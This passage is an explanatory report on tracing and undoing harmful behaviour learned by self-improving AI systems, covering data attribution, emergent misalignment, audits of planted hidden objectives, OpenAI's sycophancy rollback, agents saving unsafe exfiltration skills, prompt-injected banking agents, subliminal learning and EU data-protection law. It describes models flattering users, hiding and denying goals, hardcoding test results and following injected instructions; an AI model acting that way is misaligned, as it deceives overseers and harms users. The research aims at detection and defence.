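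Even in this case, the evidence is not proof. OpenAI does not report training a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. The investigation also identified only a reward and a large group of examples, and did not estimate how much any one example contributed.

### Estimating the influence of one record

Data attribution tries to make that finer estimate, by working out which training records caused a given output or behaviour. The direct test is to retrain the model without a record and see what changes, but that takes a full training run for every record. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

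influence = −∇L(test)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(record)

Here ∇L(record) is the gradient of the loss on one training record. H is the Hessian, also used in certified removal, which holds the curvature of the training loss for every pair of weights. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H, with the minus sign, estimates how the weights would move if the record counted slightly more in training. They move less in directions where the curvature is high, because moving in those directions raises the loss on the training data as a whole more steeply. Multiplying this movement by ∇L(test), the gradient of the loss on a test example, estimates the change in the model's behaviour, measured by its loss on that example.

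A negative influence means giving the record more weight would lower the loss on the test example, so the record made that output more likely. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the minus sign because it estimates the effect of removing the record instead.

Suppose the one-weight model trains on its two records, which pair 2 with 6 and 1 with 9, until w settles at 4.2. The test example pairs 1 with 5. Its gradient is −1.6, the second record's gradient is −9.6, and the curvature of the total loss is 10. The second record's influence is −(−1.6 × −9.6)/10, or about −1.54. The formula therefore predicts that removing it would raise the test loss by about 1.54, but retraining without it moves w to 3 and raises the test loss from 0.64 to 4, an increase of 3.36.

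The formula gives the right direction for the effect but less than half its actual size, because it calculates the effect of a tiny change and extends it in a straight line to complete removal. Removing one of two records is a large change, and the error would usually be much smaller when removing one record from thousands.

Like the proofs behind certified removal, the formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum, which rarely happens in a neural network. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that the usual fixes change what the formula estimates. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions for neural networks approximate the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly how the finished model would respond to a change in a record's importance while staying close to its current weights and outputs. That response can differ from the result of retraining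 without the record.

Computing the full Hessian of a language model is infeasible, so practical methods simplify it or leave it out. GradSim compares gradients without it. TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates it separately for each layer.

### How accurate the estimates are

The most accurate method, presented in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), avoids these shortcuts by working backwards through every step of training to calculate influence exactly. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, then repeatedly removed a random 1% of the fine-tuning data and retrained. MAGIC's predictions of the resulting losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the real ones, while existing methods did no better than guessing. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this measure the linear datamodeling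 score. It is a measure of how well the total estimated influence of the records in each subset predicts the ranking of the retrained models.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that the underlying calculation takes about as much compute as training itself. One calculation covers every training record but explains only one measured output. MAGIC also requires a smooth training procedure with fixed starting weights and a fixed data order, so it predicts how one particular run would have turned out. To apply it to a system that has been updating for months, the developer would need to be able to replay the system's whole update history.

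Methods that need less computation are much less reliable. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They kept the test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores were among the removed sentences.

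The highest share was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the highest share was 35% with one collection of text and 26% with Wikipedia. A simple keyword search scored 100% on reflexives but did worse than the best influence method on facts. These scores come from comparing each correct sentence with a nearly identical wrong one, and an investigator usually won't have the wrong one.

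A low score doesn't always mean the method failed, because some of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences found by K-FAC mentioned only one of the two names involved, for example Paris without France. A model may partly learn a fact from such sentences, so there may be no short list of records that taught it that fact.

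Tracing a learned behaviour to its source is even harder when many documents teach the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a 4-billion-weight model invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. With one document per fact, a widely used method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found under 10% of them. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question brought its success rate close to zero.

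The researchers found that only a few tokens in a document carry the useful evidence, and that standard methods obscure it by averaging over the whole document. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, already seen in gradient ascent. When the model gives 99% probability to the token that states the fact, that token keeps only 1% of its weight. Removing that factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

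Removing that factor also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts. When the researchers deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained, accuracy on those facts fell by 40%, compared with 8% with the factor left in.

Self-improving systems often learn by reinforcement learning, where attribution looks even weaker. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving a bonus to some early outputs that contained "QZXBT". The bonus outputs were a known cause of the behaviour, because in closely matched earlier runs, retraining without them reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random outputs changed nothing.

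Attribution methods picked out the bonus outputs at more than four times the rate of chance. Ranking training steps by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour, also beat chance by that much, and it did as well as the attribution methods or better in two of three runs. Among the early steps that had changed the weights, every method performed close to chance. The methods had found when the model was learning, but not which outputs caused it to learn the behaviour. When Nautiyal scored individual outputs, the results varied between runs.

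Tracing is also difficult because people often want to explain a general tendency rather than one answer. *Concept Influence* (2026) therefore measures a record's effect on a chosen behaviour instead of its effect on the loss on a test example. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that this finds records more directly related to the behaviour, whereas the standard measure picks up general subject matter.

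### Matching outputs to training text

Searching the training data for the model's own words is much faster than estimating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a response with all of a model's training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose data is public, and takes about 4.5 seconds for a response of average length.

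OLMoTrace uses an index that lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. A program can therefore find a phrase without reading all the data, as a person finds a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace finds the longest exact match starting at each point in the response and keeps the matches that are long or contain rare words. For a response of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 matches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary fits the conversation. In one example, it traced the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair" to web pages that a user could open and check.

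Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the output, or even as support for it. The model might have written the same words after learning from other documents. Small changes in wording can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in copied code breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. If OpenAI had searched its pre-training text for goblins, it would presumably have found many fantasy stories, but not the reward that made the model keep mentioning goblins.

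### Data that looks narrower than its effects

Research on emergent misalignment shows why developers may not be able to avoid the need for tracing by reading the data before training and leaving out anything with a bad influence. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But in reply to ordinary questions, it also praised Nazi ideology, gave dangerous advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

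On eight selected questions, 20% of the further-trained GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave about 50% after the same kind of training. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions in the original research.

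The same insecure code didn't have this effect when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to use in teaching. A reviewer who looked only at the code would have seen no difference between the two datasets. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect with number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil. Many of those sequences contained numbers such as 666, but *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* found that traits can pass between models even after such numbers are filtered out. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists other cases in which each training example was innocuous, including a dataset of unusual aesthetic preferences.

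### Why narrow training has broad effects

One explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of character in pre-training, and narrow training on bad answers strengthens a malicious one. To test this, Nadaf ran the same answers through a 14-billion-weight model twice, with instructions that described the speaker as reckless in one run and careful in the other. The differences in the model's activations between the two runs gave a small set of directions associated with recklessness.

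Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Blocking the same number of random directions during fine-tuning changed nothing. This is good evidence that the identified directions matter, but blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and Nadaf tested only one model.

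If such a character comes from pre-training, it should be possible to find the text behind it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that made models misaligned when strengthened, then searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They found many stories about villains and domination. These documents matched the theme of the behaviour, but fine-tuning on them did not reliably cause misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same content did.

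Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on a new character. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations for 822 test prompts were from its activations for the training data. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Recasting the same content in a different format, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

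These results suggest that a developer can predict more by running the data through the model than by reading it. However, the datasets in Li's experiments were already known to cause misalignment, and the method predicted which prompts they would affect. The experiments do not show that the method would detect a problem in a new dataset that looks harmless.

Domingues and colleagues say the cause is still disputed, because researchers have tested each explanation with different models and data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the effect is sensitive to superficial features of the training data, such as the length of responses. Overall rates of misalignment can also hide what a model has learned. When Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 datasets, some had nearly the same overall rate but differed widely on particular behaviours, such as deception and dangerous advice.

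### Audits of planted behaviours

All this tracing starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. To test whether auditors can discover an unknown behaviour, researchers plant one in a model and ask auditors to identify it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams found a hidden objective in an early exercise of this kind.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so that researchers can repeat the test many times. It contains 56 models with 14 planted behaviours between them, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The models were also trained not to admit to these behaviours. The investigator questions a model, then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them is right. The table shows its average success with different tools.

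| What the investigator could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus text for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing how the model's answers begin | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, another model generated a wide range of prompts for the investigator. None of those three tools needs access to the model's internals. Tools that do need this access helped in some cases. One of them, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. The investigator identified one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with this tool, up from 1 of 16 with chat alone. But the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with two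 of the tools that don't need internal access.

Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Good evidence did not always help. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features about programming contests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

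AuditBench counts only auditors' successes on models that have something to find. In a test from *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor also examined an ordinary Llama model with nothing planted in it. The auditor correctly concluded that the model had no hidden quirk only 8% of the time when the model's instructions forbade it to deny having a goal, and about half the time under two other sets of instructions. Most false alarms when denial was forbidden described a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which an auditor could plausibly attribute to almost any model.

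Success with planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes this question as unresolved. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, which may make planted behaviours easier to find. A habit that builds up over several generations of models, as the goblins did, may leave a much less distinct trace.

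## Can a harmful change be reversed once the system has kept learning?

A developer can usually reverse a harmful change easily if the system has not learned anything since. If it has, the developer must either give up all later improvements or separate them from the harmful change. Neither approach undoes effects outside the system, such as behavior that another model has learned from the system's outputs.

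### One bad update and ten good ones

Suppose a company updates a coding assistant every week. The first update teaches it to skip a security check, because users accept edits sooner without one. The next ten updates raise the share of tasks it completes from 60% to 70%, one percentage point per update. The company discovers the skipped check after the eleventh update. It has kept every checkpoint and all the training data, so it has three options.

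| Response | Time needed | Tasks completed afterwards | The bad habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to the checkpoint before the first update | Hours | 60% | Gone |
| Replay of the ten good updates from that checkpoint | Ten rounds of training, plus tests | Probably about 70% | May return through the later data |
| An added instruction to run the check | Minutes | About 70% | Still in the weights |

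Rolling back to an older checkpoint is the surest way to remove the habit, but the company loses all ten improvements and any repairs made in those weeks. If it had edited a customer's conversation out of the model in week 8, the older checkpoint could still reflect that conversation, and the company would have to remove it again.

Replay keeps most of the improvements, but the data from weeks 2 to 11 came from people using an assistant that skipped the check. Training on the edits they accepted could teach the assistant to skip it again, so the company would have to filter those edits first. Because of path dependence, replay would also produce a new model that needs its own tests.

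An instruction is fast and inexpensive, which is why OpenAI used one to curb its model's goblin habit. But the model may not always follow it, and the next round of training will start from weights that still contain the habit. An instruction works best as a stopgap while the company prepares a rollback or replay.

Before a rollback or replay, the company also has to find out when the habit began. If it appeared suddenly and stayed, the company can test the checkpoint from week 6 to learn which half of the period to search, then keep halving in the same way. This finds the bad update among the eleven in at most four tests. A habit that grows gradually, as the goblins did, has no single starting date. The search also requires saved checkpoints.

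### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable. It finished about five days after the release began.

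The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.94 to 0.63. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70.

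OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not report testing it by retraining the model without the new reward. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the user trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the training had rewarded, so it was poorly suited to detecting flattery. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release.

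The rollback was fairly easy because OpenAI noticed the problem within days and still had the previous version. Even so, it had to withdraw the whole update, which also included memory changes and fresher data. The ratings collected during those days remained a risk, because training on them later could reward the same flattery. OpenAI did not say whether it excluded them from later training.

### Average scores can hide damaging notes

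An agent's stored notes are easier to undo than changes to its weights, but the developer still has to notice which notes did harm. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, EvoPathBench, to track this.

EvoPathBench has 1,800 ordered streams of simulated trading tasks, based partly on real price data from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The model stays fixed while the agent's notes go through up to five updates. After each update, the researchers test a frozen copy of the notes on separate tasks. In one type of stream, the agent learns about one kind of market for two rounds and then about other kinds for three, which shows whether later notes damage the earlier skill.

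Serious losses were concentrated in a minority of streams. With SkillBoost, the learning method with the best average result, scores on the first skill rose by 0.86 points on average during the three later rounds, but they fell in 21.3% of cases, and the worst tenth of cases lost an average of 5.8 points. Some of these declines were chance, since an agent that kept no notes also had lower scores in 23.6% of cases. With another method, SkillOpt, scores fell slightly less often than they did for the agent without notes, but the worst tenth lost 12.7 points on average, compared with 7.5 for that agent. A company that looked only at how often scores fell would have missed these larger losses.

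The agents did not reliably correct outdated notes on their own. In a second type of stream, the market changed after three rounds, so a rule the agent had learned no longer held. After two rounds of contrary evidence, no method had a statistically significant advantage over keeping no notes.

Lin and colleagues also tested a safeguard that saved a new version of a skill only if it improved results in a trial and did not worsen results on earlier cases. It cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but missed improvements rose from 0% to 16.5%. The trial results agreed with later performance in only about 56% of cases, with or without the safeguard, so the safeguard reduced harm mainly by saving far fewer updates. Average scores on new tasks still rose, so in this test the safeguard helped overall despite the missed improvements.

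### Unsafe skills that outlast the task

An agent can also save a harmful procedure because the procedure completed the task. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to add a script that sends local settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard practice. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs one that sends the files out again.

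The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all using the same language model. Each task sequence alternated harmful tasks with related harmless ones and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the saved skills carried over between tasks. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there.

In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, the harm rate in the new session rose from 16.0% with no harmful tasks to 35.3% after only three and 41.3% after nine. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates barely changed the result, so they did not remove the unsafe skills.

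To reduce the harm, Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, which checks skills when the agent saves them, removes unsafe steps, and retires skills that later lead to harm. The table compares SafeEvolve with SafeEvolve-UP, a version designed to preserve more useful steps, and with SecureClaw, an existing security tool. The figures are shares of 150 tasks in new sessions.

| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
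|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |

Agents using SecureClaw completed many more tasks than agents using SafeEvolve, and the two groups differed by only one harmful task. But the SecureClaw agents also retrieved unsafe skills nearly three times as often. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues distinguish stopping a harmful event from repairing its cause. SecureClaw mostly stopped harmful events rather than repairing their causes, so the harm could return if someone turned the tool off.

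### When the useful note is also the risky one

Sometimes a developer has no obviously bad note to delete. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, let agents learn from harmless tasks in a simulated bank, then hid malicious instructions in the banking data. With SkillOpt, the agent's success on ordinary tasks rose from 74.1% to 83.7%, but the share of attacked tasks that ended with an unauthorised account change, such as a transfer, also rose, from 58.3% to 68.5%.

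Once the agent had read a malicious instruction, it carried out the attacker's goal slightly less often than before. But it came across such instructions in 94.3% of attacked tasks, up from 82.0%, apparently because it was following new notes to check past transactions and files before acting. Those checks are sensible, so deleting the notes would probably also undo some of the improvement.

Another method, ReasoningBank, largely avoided this trade-off. Success on ordinary tasks rose to 85.9%, while unauthorised changes barely increased, to 59.5%. The experiment covered one model and a single round of learning, repeated three times, so it does not show whether the risk would keep growing over many rounds.

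### Notes built on other notes

Suppose an agent wrongly records that it may pay invoices without approval. It later combines that note with five correct ones in a summary, and turns the summary into a payment routine. Deleting the incorrect note leaves the summary and the routine in place. If they are deleted too, the agent also loses what it took from the correct notes.

The developer could instead have the agent rewrite the summary and routine without the bad note, which requires a record of each note's sources. Restoring a backup of all the notes avoids that work but loses everything the agent has learned since the backup was made, just as rolling back weights does.

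Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that a model may also train on workflows that used an unsafe skill, which moves the problem into its weights. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well developers can repair such later effects, or whether the repairs last once the agent starts learning again. Repairing the notes cannot reverse a payment the agent has already made or recover files it has already sent.

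### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Rolling back a model does not change other models that have trained on its outputs. Searching those outputs for signs of the bad behaviour may not help, because of subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues first reported this in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

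1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362.
3. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. A "student", which starts from the same base model, trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

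The result depends heavily on how the student trains. With 25,800 sequences, a student that could change all its weights answered "cat" 3% of the time, while one that trained only a very small adapter did so 87% of the time. Each figure comes from the training speed that produced the strongest preference for that student, so 87% is closer to a maximum than to a typical result.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from training with adapters, usually LoRA. They found it strongest with medium-sized adapters and absent when all the weights could change. But Feng and colleagues found that the effect weakened steadily as adapters got larger, once they had tuned the training speed for each size, and that it could appear without adapters, given far more data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also produced it without adapters, by changing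 the teacher's activations instead of instructing the teacher. Adapters therefore make the effect much stronger, but it does not require them.

Penalising large changes to the weights, a common precaution, can make the problem worse. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, such penalties strengthened the hidden preference for cats. The researchers suggest this happened because the penalties favour simple solutions, and a general preference for cats may explain the data more simply than many separate patterns in the numbers.

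The trait can also be easy to miss in a test. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher that had a preference for wolves, with the standard instruction telling the student it was Qwen. When the test included the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers. Without the instruction, it mentioned them in at most 13.1%, compared with 8.9% before training.

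*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits pass most consistently between models with a shared origin, although Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. Versions of a self-improving system often share an origin, because each usually starts from the previous version or from the same base model. Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, so they are weak evidence of how often harmful traits spread in commercial training. Still, a developer who withdraws a bad checkpoint should also test every model trained on its outputs, and may have to retrain some of them.

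### Information lost through recycled outputs

A system trained on a model's outputs can also lose information that was in the original data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Rare content disappears first, and after many generations the outputs may have little variety left.

Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words, and each new model trains on 1,000 words sampled from the previous one. The chance that the first sample doesn't contain the word is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. A model that exactly matches such a sample will never produce the word, so none of its successors can learn it. The word can disappear by chance alone, whereas collapse under self-reward happens because training rewards common answers.

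Researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights, each time on text generated by the previous version. The models got worse at predicting the original text, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of it. The runs that included original text also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

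Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that new data usually adds to old data instead of replacing it. They trained successive language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on short children's stories. When each model's output replaced the earlier data, the error rose with every generation. When they added the output to the original stories and all earlier outputs, the error stayed level or fell. When they used the same amount of data but left out the original stories, the error still rose, but more slowly.

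They also analysed how error grows in a simple linear model. If the first generation adds one unit of error and the developer replaces the data each time, every later generation adds another unit, for a total of 100 after 100 generations. If the developer instead adds new data to the old, generation n adds at most 1/n<sup>2</sup> units, and the total never exceeds about 1.64.

This leaves the question open for large models that train on web data. In one of the paper's experiments on images, the error rose slowly even with accumulated data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites later work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and that each round may need fresh real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that the share of real data must stay high enough. Mixing in real data clearly helps, but the amount needed is uncertain.

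A developer can repair a collapsed model by retraining it on the original data or by returning to an early checkpoint, if either still exists. Otherwise, the developer would have to collect the missing content from people again, and new web pages may already contain text from other models.

### The price of reversal

Whether a developer can reverse a change depends mostly on what the system, and other systems, have since built on it.

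| Harmful change | Can the developer reverse it? | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The latest update to the weights | Yes, by rollback | Everything else in that update |
| An older update to the weights | Yes, by rollback; mostly, by replay | All later improvements, or the cost of repeating them |
| A note that nothing else depends on | Yes, by deletion | Any useful content in the note |
| A note that later notes build on | Yes, if the developer has a backup or a record of sources | Later notes, or the work of rewriting them |
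| A trait that other models have acquired | Only by correcting each of those models | Separate tests, and possibly retraining, for each one |
| Rare content lost from the weights | Only with real data or an early checkpoint | Retraining, or later improvements |
| A payment made or a file sent | Not by changing the system | Whatever it takes to limit the damage |

A harmful change becomes harder to reverse the longer it goes unnoticed and the faster the system updates. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the sycophancy in GPT-4o. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, a model could go through 14 more updates in that time.

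## What does the law require when a model has learned from data it should not have?

A company that trained a model on data it should not have used usually has to delete the data from its files. Courts and regulators disagree about whether it must also change or destroy the model. The answer depends largely on whether the model's weights count as containing the data.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. The right applies only on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn the consent it relied on, or it processed the data unlawfully.

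Exceptions allow an organisation to keep data that it needs for freedom of expression, a legal duty, public health or a legal claim. It can also keep data for research or archiving if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it.

None of the exceptions applies just because data is hard to remove. In May 2024, a task force of EU regulators studying ChatGPT concluded that a developer cannot use "technical impossibility" to justify breaking the law, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*.

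If the customer in the earlier example withdraws consent, the company must delete the May conversation from its logs, training files and stored notes. But Article 17 covers only personal data, meaning information relating to an identifiable person. If the weights contain no personal data, the customer has no right to have them changed.

### Hamburg's view that models contain no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argues that language models don't store personal data. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Its weights reflect how often "ller" follows "Mü" compared with, for example, "he", which would make "Mühe", the German word for effort. The commissioner considers this a pattern in the language and not information about a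 woman called Mia Müller.

The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. The commissioner argues that these all link information to a particular person or their property, while tokens and weights do not.

Researchers have extracted training data from models, but the commissioner doubts that this changes the legal answer. Under EU case law, a way of identifying someone doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. Extraction usually takes expertise and time, as well as access to the training data to confirm the result. Bypassing a developer's safeguards might also break German law.

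On this view, the customer could ask the company to correct or erase what the assistant receives and writes, but not to change the model. The company would still have to follow the law when training the model, but breaking the law then would not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

The argument about tokens fails because it would apply equally to a text file, which also stores a name as a series of numbers but can clearly contain personal data. The important question is whether someone can get the information back out. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's memorised passages covered nearly all of a Harry Potter novel, so weights can hold long, specific texts.

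Hamburg's conclusion is more plausible for a conversation that appeared only once in training, since a large model can store very little about most documents. But a model memorises some records much more strongly than others, so the conclusion could still be wrong for a particular conversation.

### The European test

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, declined to give one answer for all models. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that weights can retain personal data even though they contain no separate records. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

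- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model
- that the model would reveal such data in response to queries, whether or not the user was looking for it

When deciding whether a model is anonymous, regulators must consider every method of identifying people from it that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer has to provide evidence of anonymity, not just assert it. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

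The EDPB's test concerns what people can get out of a model, while the technical standard for unlearning concerns whether the data still influences the model. A model could therefore pass the legal test even if retraining it without the May conversation would make it behave slightly differently. But filtering the assistant's answers may not be enough to pass, because the company could still extract data directly from the weights.

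If a developer has broken the law, a regulator can fine it, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The remedy must be proportionate. The EDPB tells regulators to consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data, and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider whether the developer could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining the model.

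If a developer trains a model on personal data unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the original violation can make later use of the model unlawful too. Another company that adopts the model should check where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has already found a violation. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, although regulators can still punish the developer for the original violation.

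Each update to a system that keeps learning can add personal data to a model that was previously anonymous, so the developer would need to reassess each new version. The EDPB also suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object. This is one of several optional safeguards that can help a developer justify training without consent. Cursor trains on its users' reactions within five hours, which gives them very little time to object.

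### Later proposals and California's rule

Germany's federal data protection commissioner has since taken a different position from Hamburg's. When announcing a public consultation, the commissioner said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025).

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change concerns sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in a training set or model despite precautions. The developer would have to remove the data unless removal took disproportionate effort, in which case the developer would have to stop it from appearing in outputs or reaching other people.

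A 2024 amendment to California's privacy statute, in force since January 2025, recognises that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator who wrote the bill, told Bloomberg Tax she was dismayed by Hamburg's position. The amendment makes it harder for a company to argue that deletion requests can never apply to models, but it does not specify how to remove one person's information from the weights.

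### Two copyright rulings in one month

Copyright law raises the similar question of whether a model trained on a work contains a copy of it. Courts in Munich and London gave different answers in November 2025.

In the Munich case, GEMA, an organisation that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which OpenAI had used to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers switched off web search, asked ChatGPT simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" and received the lyrics with some changes. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), treats the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model. GEMA did not have to identify a separate record of each song, because a work spread across the weights still counts as a copy if people can get the model to reproduce it.

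German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied this exception to copies made while preparing the training data, but not to training the model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers because users needed only simple questions to get them.

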